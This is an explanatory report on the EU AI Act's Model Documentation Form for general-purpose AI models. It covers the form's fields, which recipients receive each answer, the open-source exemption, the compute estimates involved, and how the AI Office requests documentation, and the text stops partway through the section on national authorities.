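# The Model Documentation Form in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI: Fields, Recipients and Legal Reach

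## The documentation duty and the Code that supplies the form

The Model Documentation Form is a template that developers of large AI models use to record facts about a model for EU regulators and for companies that build products on it. Its fields include the model's name, size, licence, training data and energy use. The form is an appendix to the Transparency Chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary rulebook dated 10 July 2025. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has a fillable copy to download. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes the duty to document, and following the Code is one way for a developer to show that it has met that duty.

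### Models, providers and authorities

The Act regulates AI models separately from AI systems. A chatbot on a website is a system, and the language model that produces its answers is a model. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

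That definition contains no number, so the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can still qualify if it is broadly capable. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

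A provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge and wherever the provider is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions a model from a contractor and then markets it is the provider, and the contractor is not. A company that uploads its model to another firm's repository remains the provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, the company has to document only the modification.

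The Code defines a downstream provider as a provider of an AI system who intends to build the general-purpose model into that system, such as a software firm making a customer-service assistant on top of another company's model. The word "intends" extends the definition to firms that have not yet built anything. The Act defines the term differently. Its definition refers to a provider who integrates a model, without mentioning intention, and it also includes companies that build systems on their own models.

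The AI Office and national competent authorities share supervision under the Act. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and in law any reference to it is a reference to the Commission. National competent authorities are the member states' own supervisors. They include market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, and notifying authorities, which designate and monitor the bodies that certify products. National authorities deal mostly with AI systems, but they may need a model's documentation when, for example, they are checking a high-risk system whose maker bought the underlying model from another company and cannot answer every question about it. They then request it through the AI Office.

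An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, slightly changed the division between the two levels. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Office has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose maker also made the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definitions of provider, AI Office and national competent authority did not change.

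### The two duties in Article 53(1)

The form serves two duties in Article 53(1) of the Act. The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Point (a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of ...", keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office and the national authorities on request. It does not require the provider to send the documentation to anyone unasked. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of this documentation. Section 1 applies to all models, and Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class.

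Point (b) requires the provider to draw up information for downstream providers, keep it up to date and make it available to them, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The information must include at least the items listed in Annex XII. It must also give these makers of AI systems "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. A provider could in principle supply every item in Annex XII and still not meet these further requirements.

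The same paragraph requires providers to have a copyright policy (point (c)) and to publish a summary of the content they used for training (point (d)). Those are separate documents, and completing the form does not fulfil either duty.

The form puts the material for points (a) and (b) into one document. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* presents this as a convenience for signatories, the providers that have signed the Code. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the chapter as co-chair and vice-chair of the responsible working group, confined it to Section 1 of Annex XI and to Annex XII. Section 2 of Annex XI falls to the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, which also requires a separate safety document, the Model Report. As a result, the form has no field for evaluation results, although point (a) of Article 53 expressly mentions them.

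The Commission can amend the lists in both annexes as technology develops, and it can specify how providers should measure quantities such as training compute and energy use.

### The standing of the Code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The Code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the transparency chapter contains one of its twelve commitments.

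The Act provides for such codes and requires the AI Office and the AI Board, through which the member states take part, to assess whether a code covers the relevant obligations. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the Board found the Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). The duties began to apply the next day.

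Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is published. A provider that follows such a standard enjoys a legal presumption of compliance, to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code, even one assessed as adequate, and Oliver and Bommasani state in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that completes every field could still be in breach, for instance if its answers were wrong.

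Signing still has practical value. For signatories, the European Commission plans to focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when setting fines. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory will therefore probably have to compare its documentation with the form, field by field, to explain why it is good enough.

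As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include the US companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. A provider may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of the Code on that subject. According to the Commission's page, xAI must therefore demonstrate that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations by alternative adequate means. It has the same duty to document its models as every other provider. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported in 2025 that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel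 Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that in his view go far beyond the Act. He objected to the Code as a whole and did not single out the form in the passage ITPro quotes.

### Measures 1.1 to 1.3

The transparency chapter's one commitment breaks down into three measures.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to have documented "at least all the information referred to in the Model Documentation Form" when it places a model on the market. Signatories "may choose to complete" the form to comply, so the form is optional even though the information is compulsory for them. A signatory that keeps the same facts in an internal database, or across several engineering documents, satisfies the measure as long as nothing on the form is missing. In the Code, "Model Documentation" means this information, however it is recorded.

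Secondary accounts sometimes miss this distinction. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language guide, says that the documentation "must follow" the standardised form, but the Code's text does not support that. The difference may be small in practice, since a provider that has to gather every item on the form has little reason to invent another layout. Still, it matters to anyone comparing providers, because the Code does not guarantee that two signatories' files will have similar layouts.

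Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to update the Model Documentation when the information in it changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. They must keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories publish contact details, normally on their website, through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request access to the documentation. They give the AI Office what it formally requests, within the period it sets, and give downstream providers the part of the documentation intended for them. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances and subject to the protection of trade secrets. The measure gives the public no right to the documentation and only encourages signatories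 to consider whether they can publish it in whole or in part.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories check the documented information for quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alteration. The measure encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any.

### The open-source exemption

Points (a) and (b) do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters (the numerical weights that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. The three measures do not apply to such a provider either. The reasoning is that a model anyone can download and inspect is already fairly transparent. However, the weights reveal little about the training data, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

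The European Commission reads the conditions for the open-source exemption strictly. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may sell optional support but may not make money from access to the model, which rules out a model available solely on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded platform. The published information on use must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. An exempt provider therefore has to publish some facts that other providers need to share only with downstream providers and authorities.

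The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level. The provider of such a model must produce the full documentation required under both points, even if the model's licence is open.

### When the duties apply

The documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Downstream providers can complain about model providers through a dedicated channel, which the Commission announced in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose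 AI models* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. He describes supervision before that month as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects the necessary documentation to exist.

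Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2027 date may also cover later versions of those models. The European Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the initial, most expensive stage of training) as a single model, and applies the 2027 date to older models throughout their life. On that reading, a provider that released a new version in 2026, built on a model already on the market in early 2025, would have until August 2027 to comply.

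## The form's eight parts and its types of answer

The final form has 36 labelled fields in eight parts, with two lines above them for the document's date and version number. The European Commission's fillable copy is a Word file.

The first part, general information, identifies the model and its provider. The provider gives the model's unique identifier (the form's example is Llama 3.1-405B), the collection it belongs to and the public versions the document covers. As evidence that a copy of the model is genuine, the provider can supply a secure hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can give the web address of the service instead. The second part, model properties, covers the model's design, its size and the kinds of input and output it handles.

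The part on distribution and licences covers how customers get access to the model. A customer with weights-level access can download it, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and receive outputs. The provider also lists any extra assets it makes available, such as training data or evaluation code. The part on use covers what the model is for and what a company needs to build it into a product.

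The part on the training process has two free-text entries, one on how the provider trained the model and one on why it made its main choices. The data part is the largest, with eight fields, several of which cover testing and validation data as well as training data. The last two parts cover computational resources and energy.

The table lists every field in the Word file, *Model Documentation Form*. Word counts are recommended lengths.

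| Part | Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Date last updated | Date |
| | Document version number | Text |
| General information | Legal name of the provider | Text |
| | Model name | Identifier, collection and list of public versions |
| | Model authenticity | Hash, web address or other evidence, where available |
| | Release date | Date |
| | Union market release date | Date |
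| | Model dependencies | Names and versions of base models, or "N/A" |
| Model properties | Model architecture | General description, 20 words |
| | Design specifications of the model | General description, 100 words |
| | Input modalities | Tick-boxes; maximum size for each, or "N/A" |
| | Output modalities | Tick-boxes; maximum size for each, or "N/A" |
| | Total model size | Number of parameters to at least two significant figures; tick-box for one of eight bands |
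| Distribution and licences | Distribution channels | List of channels in the EU, with links and level of access; list of channels open to downstream providers |
| | Licence | Link, or statement that none exists; type of licence; list of additional assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy | Link, copy or statement that none exists |
| | Intended uses | Intended or restricted uses, 200 words, or "N/A" |
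| | Type and nature of AI systems | Suitable or unsuitable systems, up to 300 words |
| | Technical means for integration | General description, 100 words |
| | Required hardware | Description, 100 words, or "N/A" |
| | Required software | Description, 100 words, or "N/A" |
| Training process | Design specifications of the training process | General description, 400 words |
| | Decision rationale | Description, 200 words |
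| Data | Data type | Tick-boxes |
| | Data provenance | Tick-boxes |
| | How data was obtained and selected | Description, 300 words |
| | Number of data points | Number to at least one significant figure; number to at least two |
| | Scope and main characteristics | General description, 200 words |
| | Data curation methodologies | General description, 300 words |
| | Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Description, 400 words |
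| | Measures to detect identifiable biases | Description, 200 words |
| Computational resources | Training time | One of four ranges; calendar days and hardware days to at least one significant figure |
| | Computation used for training | Order of magnitude; number to at least two significant figures |
| | Measurement methodology | Description |
| Energy | Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, or "N/A" |
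| | Measurement methodology | Description, 100 words |
| | Computation used for inference (running the finished model) | Number to at least two significant figures |
| | Measurement methodology | Description of the task and hardware |

### Tick-boxes and size bands

Providers tick boxes for the types of input, output and data, which can be text, images, audio, video or something else. Ticks are easy to compare across models but contain little detail. Providers also give a maximum size for each type of input and output. The form does not specify a unit, so one provider could state its text limit in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and another in characters.

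The provenance field has boxes for web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, and data from other means. For definitions, the form refers providers to the AI Office's template for the public training summary, so each category should mean the same thing in both documents. A tick shows only that the provider used a source, so a model trained almost entirely on crawled web pages has the same box ticked as one that took 1% of its data from them. Providers could give the proportions in the free-text field on how they obtained their data, but its instructions do not mention proportions.

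Oliver and Bommasani's earlier version of the form, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), had an additional box for data that people had annotated or created, potentially through third parties. The final form omits this box, and providers describe their annotation methods in free text.

Boxes also record the model's size, in eight bands:

- 1 to 500 million parameters
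- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- more than 1 trillion

The form records model size in bands of total parameters, so a model with 110 billion parameters shares a band with one of 490 billion, while models of 95 and 105 billion fall into different bands. Total parameters can be a misleading measure for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the form has no field for the number used per token. The top band has no upper limit. A later edition could divide it, since the European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

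### Numbers and their precision

Two significant figures keep rounding errors small. The form's example of 7.3 × 10^10 parameters covers 72.5 to 73.5 billion. With one significant figure, 3 × 10^13 tokens covers 25 to 35 trillion.

An order of magnitude is much vaguer, and the form does not specify whether providers should round to the nearest power of ten or round down. For a model whose training took 9 × 10^24 operations, one provider could enter 10^24 and another 10^25. This is awkward because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

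Model size, data size, training time and training compute each appear in a coarse and a precise version, and only the AI Office can obtain the precise one. The precise figures let it check one answer against another. The European Commission's guidelines give a formula for the training compute of some large language models that use all their parameters for every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in floating-point operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The form's sample figures of 7.3 × 10^10 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens give about 6.6 × 10^24 operations. If a provider reported ten times as much compute for such a model, the AI Office would have a reason to ask why. The coarse answers of 50 to 100 billion parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens would be compatible with between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

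Even the precise figures may not be enough, because the form records the size of the dataset and the formula needs the number of tokens processed during training. The two differ if the provider runs through the data more than once. One model in the guidelines was trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens with 164 passes, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Using the dataset's size in the formula would give a result 164 times too low. The form has no field for the number of passes, although its sample answer on the training process mentions it.

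Hardware days, the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran, allow a second check. The form's example is 4 × 10^5 days on Nvidia's A100 chip and 2 × 10^5 days on its faster H100. At the chip speeds and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples, that comes to roughly 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Actual utilisation could be quite different, and the form has no field for it.

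Under the guidelines, a provider checking whether its model crosses a compute threshold may use any estimation method it judges accurate to within 30%. If the estimate is 2.4 × 10^25, the true value could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25, so the second digit means little. The form sets no error margin of its own.

The definition of training compute also depends on whether the model has systemic risk. Under the guidelines, providers of models without systemic risk count only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Providers of models with systemic risk also count other computation that improves the model's capabilities, such as generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out computation used for evaluations and failed experiments.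 The form's methodology field is therefore important for comparing two figures. Providers must describe their own method there unless the Commission has adopted a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) that prescribes one.

### Free text and the provider's choices

Fifteen fields have a recommended length, and a provider that followed every recommendation would write about 3,000 words. The recommendations range from 20 words for the architecture to 400 words each for the training process and the measures to detect unsuitable data. Providers may write more or less than recommended. Some free-text fields, including the one on how the provider measured training compute, have no recommended length.

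Each of the two 400-word fields combines material that the March draft put in separate fields. In that draft, Oliver and Bommasani recommended 200 words on the training process and had a separate field for the relevance of different parameters. They also had separate fields for illegal or harmful content (300 words) and personal data (200 words). The final form covers both subjects in its field on unsuitable sources, but its wording on personal data is narrower. The draft covered measures addressing the prevalence of personal data in general, whereas the final form refers to personal data "leading to its unlawful processing".

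Six fields call for only a "general description", including those on architecture, the training process and data curation. The form's sample answer on the training process, which has fewer than 80 words, describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and then learns from human preferences. That description would fit many language models. A provider that gave an equally general answer could reasonably argue that it had followed the instructions, but the AI Office would learn little about how the model differs from others. The AI Office can request more information if it needs it.

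In two fields, the provider can choose whether to state what is included or what is excluded. Under intended uses, it can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits beyond those already banned by law. Under types of AI system, it can list either those that suit the model or those that don't. Suppose a software firm wants to build a tool for sorting medical enquiries. If the provider has listed customer support and translation as intended uses, the firm can see that its plan lies outside them. If the provider has listed only prohibited uses and sorting medical enquiries is not among them, the firm knows that the provider permits the use, but not whether the provider designed or tested the model for it.

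This freedom is limited because the description of uses must match the provider's own instructions, terms and conditions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that advertises its model for programming, for example, cannot leave programming out of a list of intended uses.

The fields on unsuitable data and bias cover methods "if any", so a provider that did nothing to detect illegal content in its training data could complete the relevant field by saying so. The form requires this disclosure, but any duty to filter the data would have to come from elsewhere.

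### Links and "N/A"

Providers can answer some fields with a link, for example to a licence or an acceptable use policy. Links lead the reader to the current text, but they make record-keeping harder. A company can rewrite its policy without changing the address, so a form from 2025 could lead to the policy of 2027. To avoid this, the provider may attach a copy of the acceptable use policy instead. For licences, the final form calls for a link or, failing that, a copy if the AI Office requests one.

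"N/A" has several meanings in the form. Under model dependencies, it means the model is not a modification of someone else's. Under input size, it means the provider has not defined a maximum, and under hardware it can mean that customers use the model over the internet and need no special equipment. For intended uses, the provider may enter "N/A" if describing either intended or restricted uses would be incompatible with the licence. For energy, the provider may enter it if they lack the information to make an estimate. Anyone counting completed fields across several forms would have to treat these cases differently.

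### Fine-tuned and modified models

The model dependencies field applies to models made by modifying or fine-tuning one or more general-purpose models already on the market. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The provider of the new model names each original model and, if several versions were on the market, the version it used.

In the chapter's recitals, Oliver and Bommasani cite proportionality as the reason the rest of a modifier's documentation covers only the modification. They follow recital 109 of the Act, which suggests that the modifier could add to the existing documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the content is the changes made and the new training data. A modifier may have no access to the original developer's records, so it could be unable to fulfil a duty to describe the whole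 model.

The guidelines' one-third test determines who has this duty. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^24 operations for further training exceeds a third of that figure, so it normally becomes a provider. It would name the original under model dependencies and describe its own training and data in the other fields. A company that uses 5 × 10^23 operations would normally not have to document anything.

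Many modifiers will not know how much compute the original model took to train, because the form does not mark that answer for downstream providers. If they cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to be large enough to count, though it thought the number could grow.

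Oliver and Bommasani's March draft also required providers to attach or link to the original model's documentation, or state that it was not accessible. The final form requires only the original model's name, so a customer of the modified model has to obtain the original's documentation separately. That documentation may not exist, because the original may fall under the open-source exemption or its provider may have until August 2027 to comply. In those cases, a modifier can complete the form correctly while most of the model's training history remains undocumented.

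When a provider fine-tunes its own model, all its versions from one pre-training run count as a single model, even if it markets a later version under a new name, according to the questions and answers of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, because it could not yet find a good boundary between minor and major changes. The provider therefore adds the later version to the list of versions under "model name" and updates the existing documentation.

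This can make the form awkward to complete. If versions from one training run differ in size or maximum input, a single document has only one set of fields for them, and there are no instructions for recording the differences. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether two releases should share a document, because the Commission acknowledges that the answer can depend on technical details that are not public.

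### Versions, retention and checks

The date and version number at the top of the form help a provider meet its duty to keep the documentation current. The Code limits that duty to "relevant changes", but it does not define "relevant" or set a deadline for updates. The form has no prescribed numbering scheme and no field for listing changes, so a reader has to compare version 4 with version 3 to see what is new.

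The form's field for the Union market release date has a practical use because signatories keep earlier versions of the form for ten years from that date. The March draft set a longer period, which ended ten years after the provider withdrew the model. For a model released in September 2025 and withdrawn in September 2030, the draft would have required the provider to keep old versions until 2040, while the final Code lets it discard them in 2035.

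The ten-year period starts when the model is released on the market, so providers must keep later versions of the documentation for less time. If a provider replaces a version nine years after the model's release, it needs to keep the old one for only one more year. On the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model, releasing a new version of the model does not restart the ten years. The separate duty to keep the current documentation up to date lasts throughout the model's life.

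The form has no space for evidence of the quality checks that the Code requires. It has no signature line and no field for the name of a responsible person or the date of a check. A provider that wants to prove later who verified its figures, and how, will need to keep separate records.

### From a planned PDF to a Word file

The March draft contained a static preview of a planned interactive PDF. A button at the bottom, labelled "Generate form for downstream providers", was meant to let a provider using Acrobat Reader produce a second PDF containing only the answers intended for downstream providers. The button did not work in the preview, but Oliver and Bommasani promised that the form would be fully interactive and editable in the final draft of the Code.

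The Word file lets providers type answers and pick dates, but it has no such button. A provider that uses it must prepare the downstream copy itself, by deleting the answers meant only for authorities or by building a separate document. A provider deleting answers could easily leave in the exact number of parameters, for instance, which sits directly above the size band, and so give customers a figure the form reserves for the AI Office.

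Word files are also easy to alter by accident, so a careful provider would restrict editing or store a locked copy of each version.

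## Who sees each answer, and how authorities ask for it

Each answer on the form has three boxes beside it, one for each possible recipient: the AI Office, national competent authorities and downstream providers. The drafters ticked these boxes in advance, so the model's provider does not decide who each answer is for.

Several of the 36 fields have more than one row of boxes, usually because one recipient gets a precise answer and another a rough one. The form has 45 entries if each row is counted separately. The AI Office is a recipient of 35 entries, national authorities of 33 and downstream providers of 23. The table groups the entries by which recipients are ticked in the *Model Documentation Form*.

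| Recipients | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | Provider's legal name; model name; both release dates; model dependencies; architecture; types of input; types of output; acceptable use policy; intended uses; suitable AI systems; data type; data provenance; data curation |
| AI Office and national authorities | 15 | Model authenticity; model design; distribution channels with links and level of access; link to the licence; training process; decision rationale; how data was obtained; scope of the data; unsuitable sources; biases; method of measuring training compute; training energy and its method; inference compute and its method |
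| Downstream providers only | 6 | Maximum output size; channels open to them; type of licence; technical means for integration; required hardware; required software |
| AI Office only | 4 | Exact number of parameters; data points to two significant figures; training time in days and hardware days; training compute to two significant figures |
| National authorities only | 3 | Data points to one significant figure; range of training time; order of magnitude of training compute |
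| AI Office and downstream providers | 2 | Maximum input size; additional assets |
| National authorities and downstream providers | 1 | Size band |

Most of the entries that go to all three recipients identify the model or set out what customers may do with it. The data curation entry is an exception, and its recommended 300 words are the only long description of the training data that downstream providers receive. The entries that go only to the two authorities mostly cover how the provider built the model, including the training method, data filtering and energy use.

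A signatory has to give downstream providers the answers ticked for them, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it can also give them the rest or publish the whole document.

### Irregular ticks

A few ticks are hard to explain. The AI Office receives a model's maximum input size but not its maximum output size, which goes only to downstream providers. National authorities receive neither. The ticks are the same in the Word file and in Oliver and Bommasani's chapter, so they did not come from an error in converting one to the other.

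The Act's annexes partly explain this. Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, includes the maximum size of inputs and outputs, while Annex XI, the list for authorities, mentions only their modality and format. On that basis, neither maximum would go to the AI Office, and the tick for input size looks like a mistake.

National authorities also do not receive the list of additional assets, such as evaluation code, which the other two recipients get. Downstream providers are told the type of licence but do not get the link to its text, which goes to the authorities. This omission should cause few problems, because a customer normally has to accept the licence or terms of service before using the model.

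The file also has a row between the architecture and design fields that contains three ticks but no text. If the ticks applied to the design field, downstream providers would receive the description of the model's design, but the boxes beside that description indicate that they should not. The design field also ends with "If any other please specify", which makes sense only in a tick-box field. The row and this wording are both probably left over from editing, and it is safer to rely on the boxes beside the description.

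These irregularities have little practical effect. Companies that sell access to a model usually publish its size limits for developers, and the AI Office can request information whether or not the form's AI Office box is ticked.

### One model at three levels of detail

A hypothetical model shows who learns what from the form's precise and rough figures. It has 7.3 × 10^10 parameters, and its provider trained it on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens in a single pass over the data. Training took about 7.0 × 10^24 operations, estimated at six per parameter per token. It ran for 80 days on 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2 × 10^5 hardware days.

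| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.6 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | No answer |
| Training time | 80 days; 2 × 10^5 H100-days | 1 to 3 months | No answer |
| Training compute | 7.0 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 or 10^25 operations | No answer |

The AI Office can check these figures against one another. Dividing the compute by the hardware days gives about 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. If the result were 150%, at least one of the answers would be wrong.

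National authorities cannot make this check because they do not receive the hardware days. They also cannot tell from the order of magnitude whether the model is above or below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, since a provider rounding to the nearest power of ten enters 10^25 for both 7.0 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations. The size band and the rounded token count are too coarse to show which side of the threshold the model is on. This is inconvenient for national officials, but it should not affect the model's classification, which is the AI Office's job.

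The rounding also hides less from national authorities than it appears to, because they receive the amount of computation the model uses for a fixed task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to two significant figures. A model that uses all its parameters for every token needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the invented model would need about 1.5 × 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens. Dividing by 200,000 gives 7.5 × 10^10 parameters, within 3% of the exact number that the form reserves for the AI Office.

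Energy use is another clue. At 700 watts each, the invented model's chips would use about 3,400 megawatt-hours during training, plus whatever the cooling and other equipment used. National authorities receive the energy figure to two significant figures, so an engineer who knew the type of chip could estimate the hardware days from it. A provider could also accidentally disclose the exact number of parameters and tokens to both authorities if it wrote out its calculation in the field on how it measured training compute.

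Downstream providers receive none of these entries, so the size band is more effective at concealing the exact figure from them.

### From two columns to three

The separate column for national authorities appeared late in the drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, December 2024) set out the required information in a table with only two columns, one for the AI Office and national authorities together, on request, and one for downstream providers.

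Under that draft, downstream providers would have received the total number of parameters and the number active during inference. The final form does not cover active parameters. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues also ticked the downstream column for a general description of the training, testing and validation data, and for the level of access available through each distribution channel. The final form reserves both for authorities.

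Under the December table, the authorities would have received much more detail about data than they do now. It included the share of data from each kind of source, the names of the web crawlers used, and the names of organisations that managed human annotators, with the number and location of the workers. None of these is a specific item on the final form.

One change went the other way. The December draft had ticks in both columns for the technical means of building the model into a system, and cited both annexes as the reason, but the final form has a tick only for downstream providers.

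The form first appeared in the March 2025 draft, where Oliver and Bommasani gave national authorities their own column. In that draft, only the number of parameters appeared as both an exact figure and a band. Each of the other quantities had a single figure, so the rough versions for national authorities were added between March and July.

Trade secrets were one concern during drafting. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving the number of data points to two significant figures and proposed ranges instead. The final form partly addresses this objection by giving national authorities only one significant figure, though the AI Office still receives two. The drafters also added rougher versions of the figures for training time and training compute, to which the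 submission had not objected.

The final chapter does not explain the change. A plausible reason is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of offices that hold an exact figure, and each of the EU's 27 member states has its own authorities. An authority checking a recruitment tool would also rarely need to know exactly how much compute went into the underlying model.

### Supply to downstream providers

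According to the form's header, providers should make the answers meant for downstream providers available "proactively", while authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office requests them. Measure 1.2 makes this contrast less clear, because it refers to downstream providers requesting access and does not specify whether a signatory should wait for a request. A company that offers its model for download cannot know every firm that plans to build on it, so some firms will have to ask either way.

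The Code sets a 14-day limit for providing additional information but no deadline for sending the standard answers. The March draft set no fixed period for either and only required signatories to act "in a timely manner".

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, criticised the March version for requiring providers to disclose only "contact details". The final Code still requires them to disclose only those details to the general public, but signatories commit to giving downstream providers about half of the form's entries. If a signatory refuses, downstream providers can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act.

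### Requests from the AI Office

The AI Office's power to demand documentation comes from the Act and covers all providers of general-purpose models, including those that did not sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. Article 55 sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A request can therefore go well beyond the form.

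Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it makes a request. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for assessing compliance, and the AI Office had already held some before its enforcement powers began. The Office can so learn a good deal about a model without sending a formal request.

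The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office, can also prompt a request when it needs information for its own work. The form has no column for the panel, so the ticks do not show everyone who might see an answer.

The Code sets two different limits on requests. The form's header restricts them to items "strictly necessary" for the authorities' tasks at the time of the request, while Measure 1.2 requires only that the items be "necessary". The March version of the measure also used "strictly necessary". A provider resisting a broad request could cite the header, and the AI Office could cite the measure in reply.

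The Act probably makes that argument unimportant. Article 78 (reproduced on the RGPD website) allows authorities to request only data strictly necessary for assessing the risk of AI systems and for exercising their powers. The rule covers the Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the stricter test applies whichever wording of the Code prevails.

How much the test protects a provider depends on why the authority wants the information. If the AI Office is checking whether a provider has documented its model properly, every entry is relevant and a request for the whole document is easy to justify. A request for the energy used to train a model would be harder to justify if the authority were only investigating whether a product built on that model discriminates against job applicants.

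### Requests on behalf of national authorities

Paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out the main procedure for national authorities to obtain documentation through the AI Office. Market surveillance authorities can use this procedure when investigating a high-risk system.

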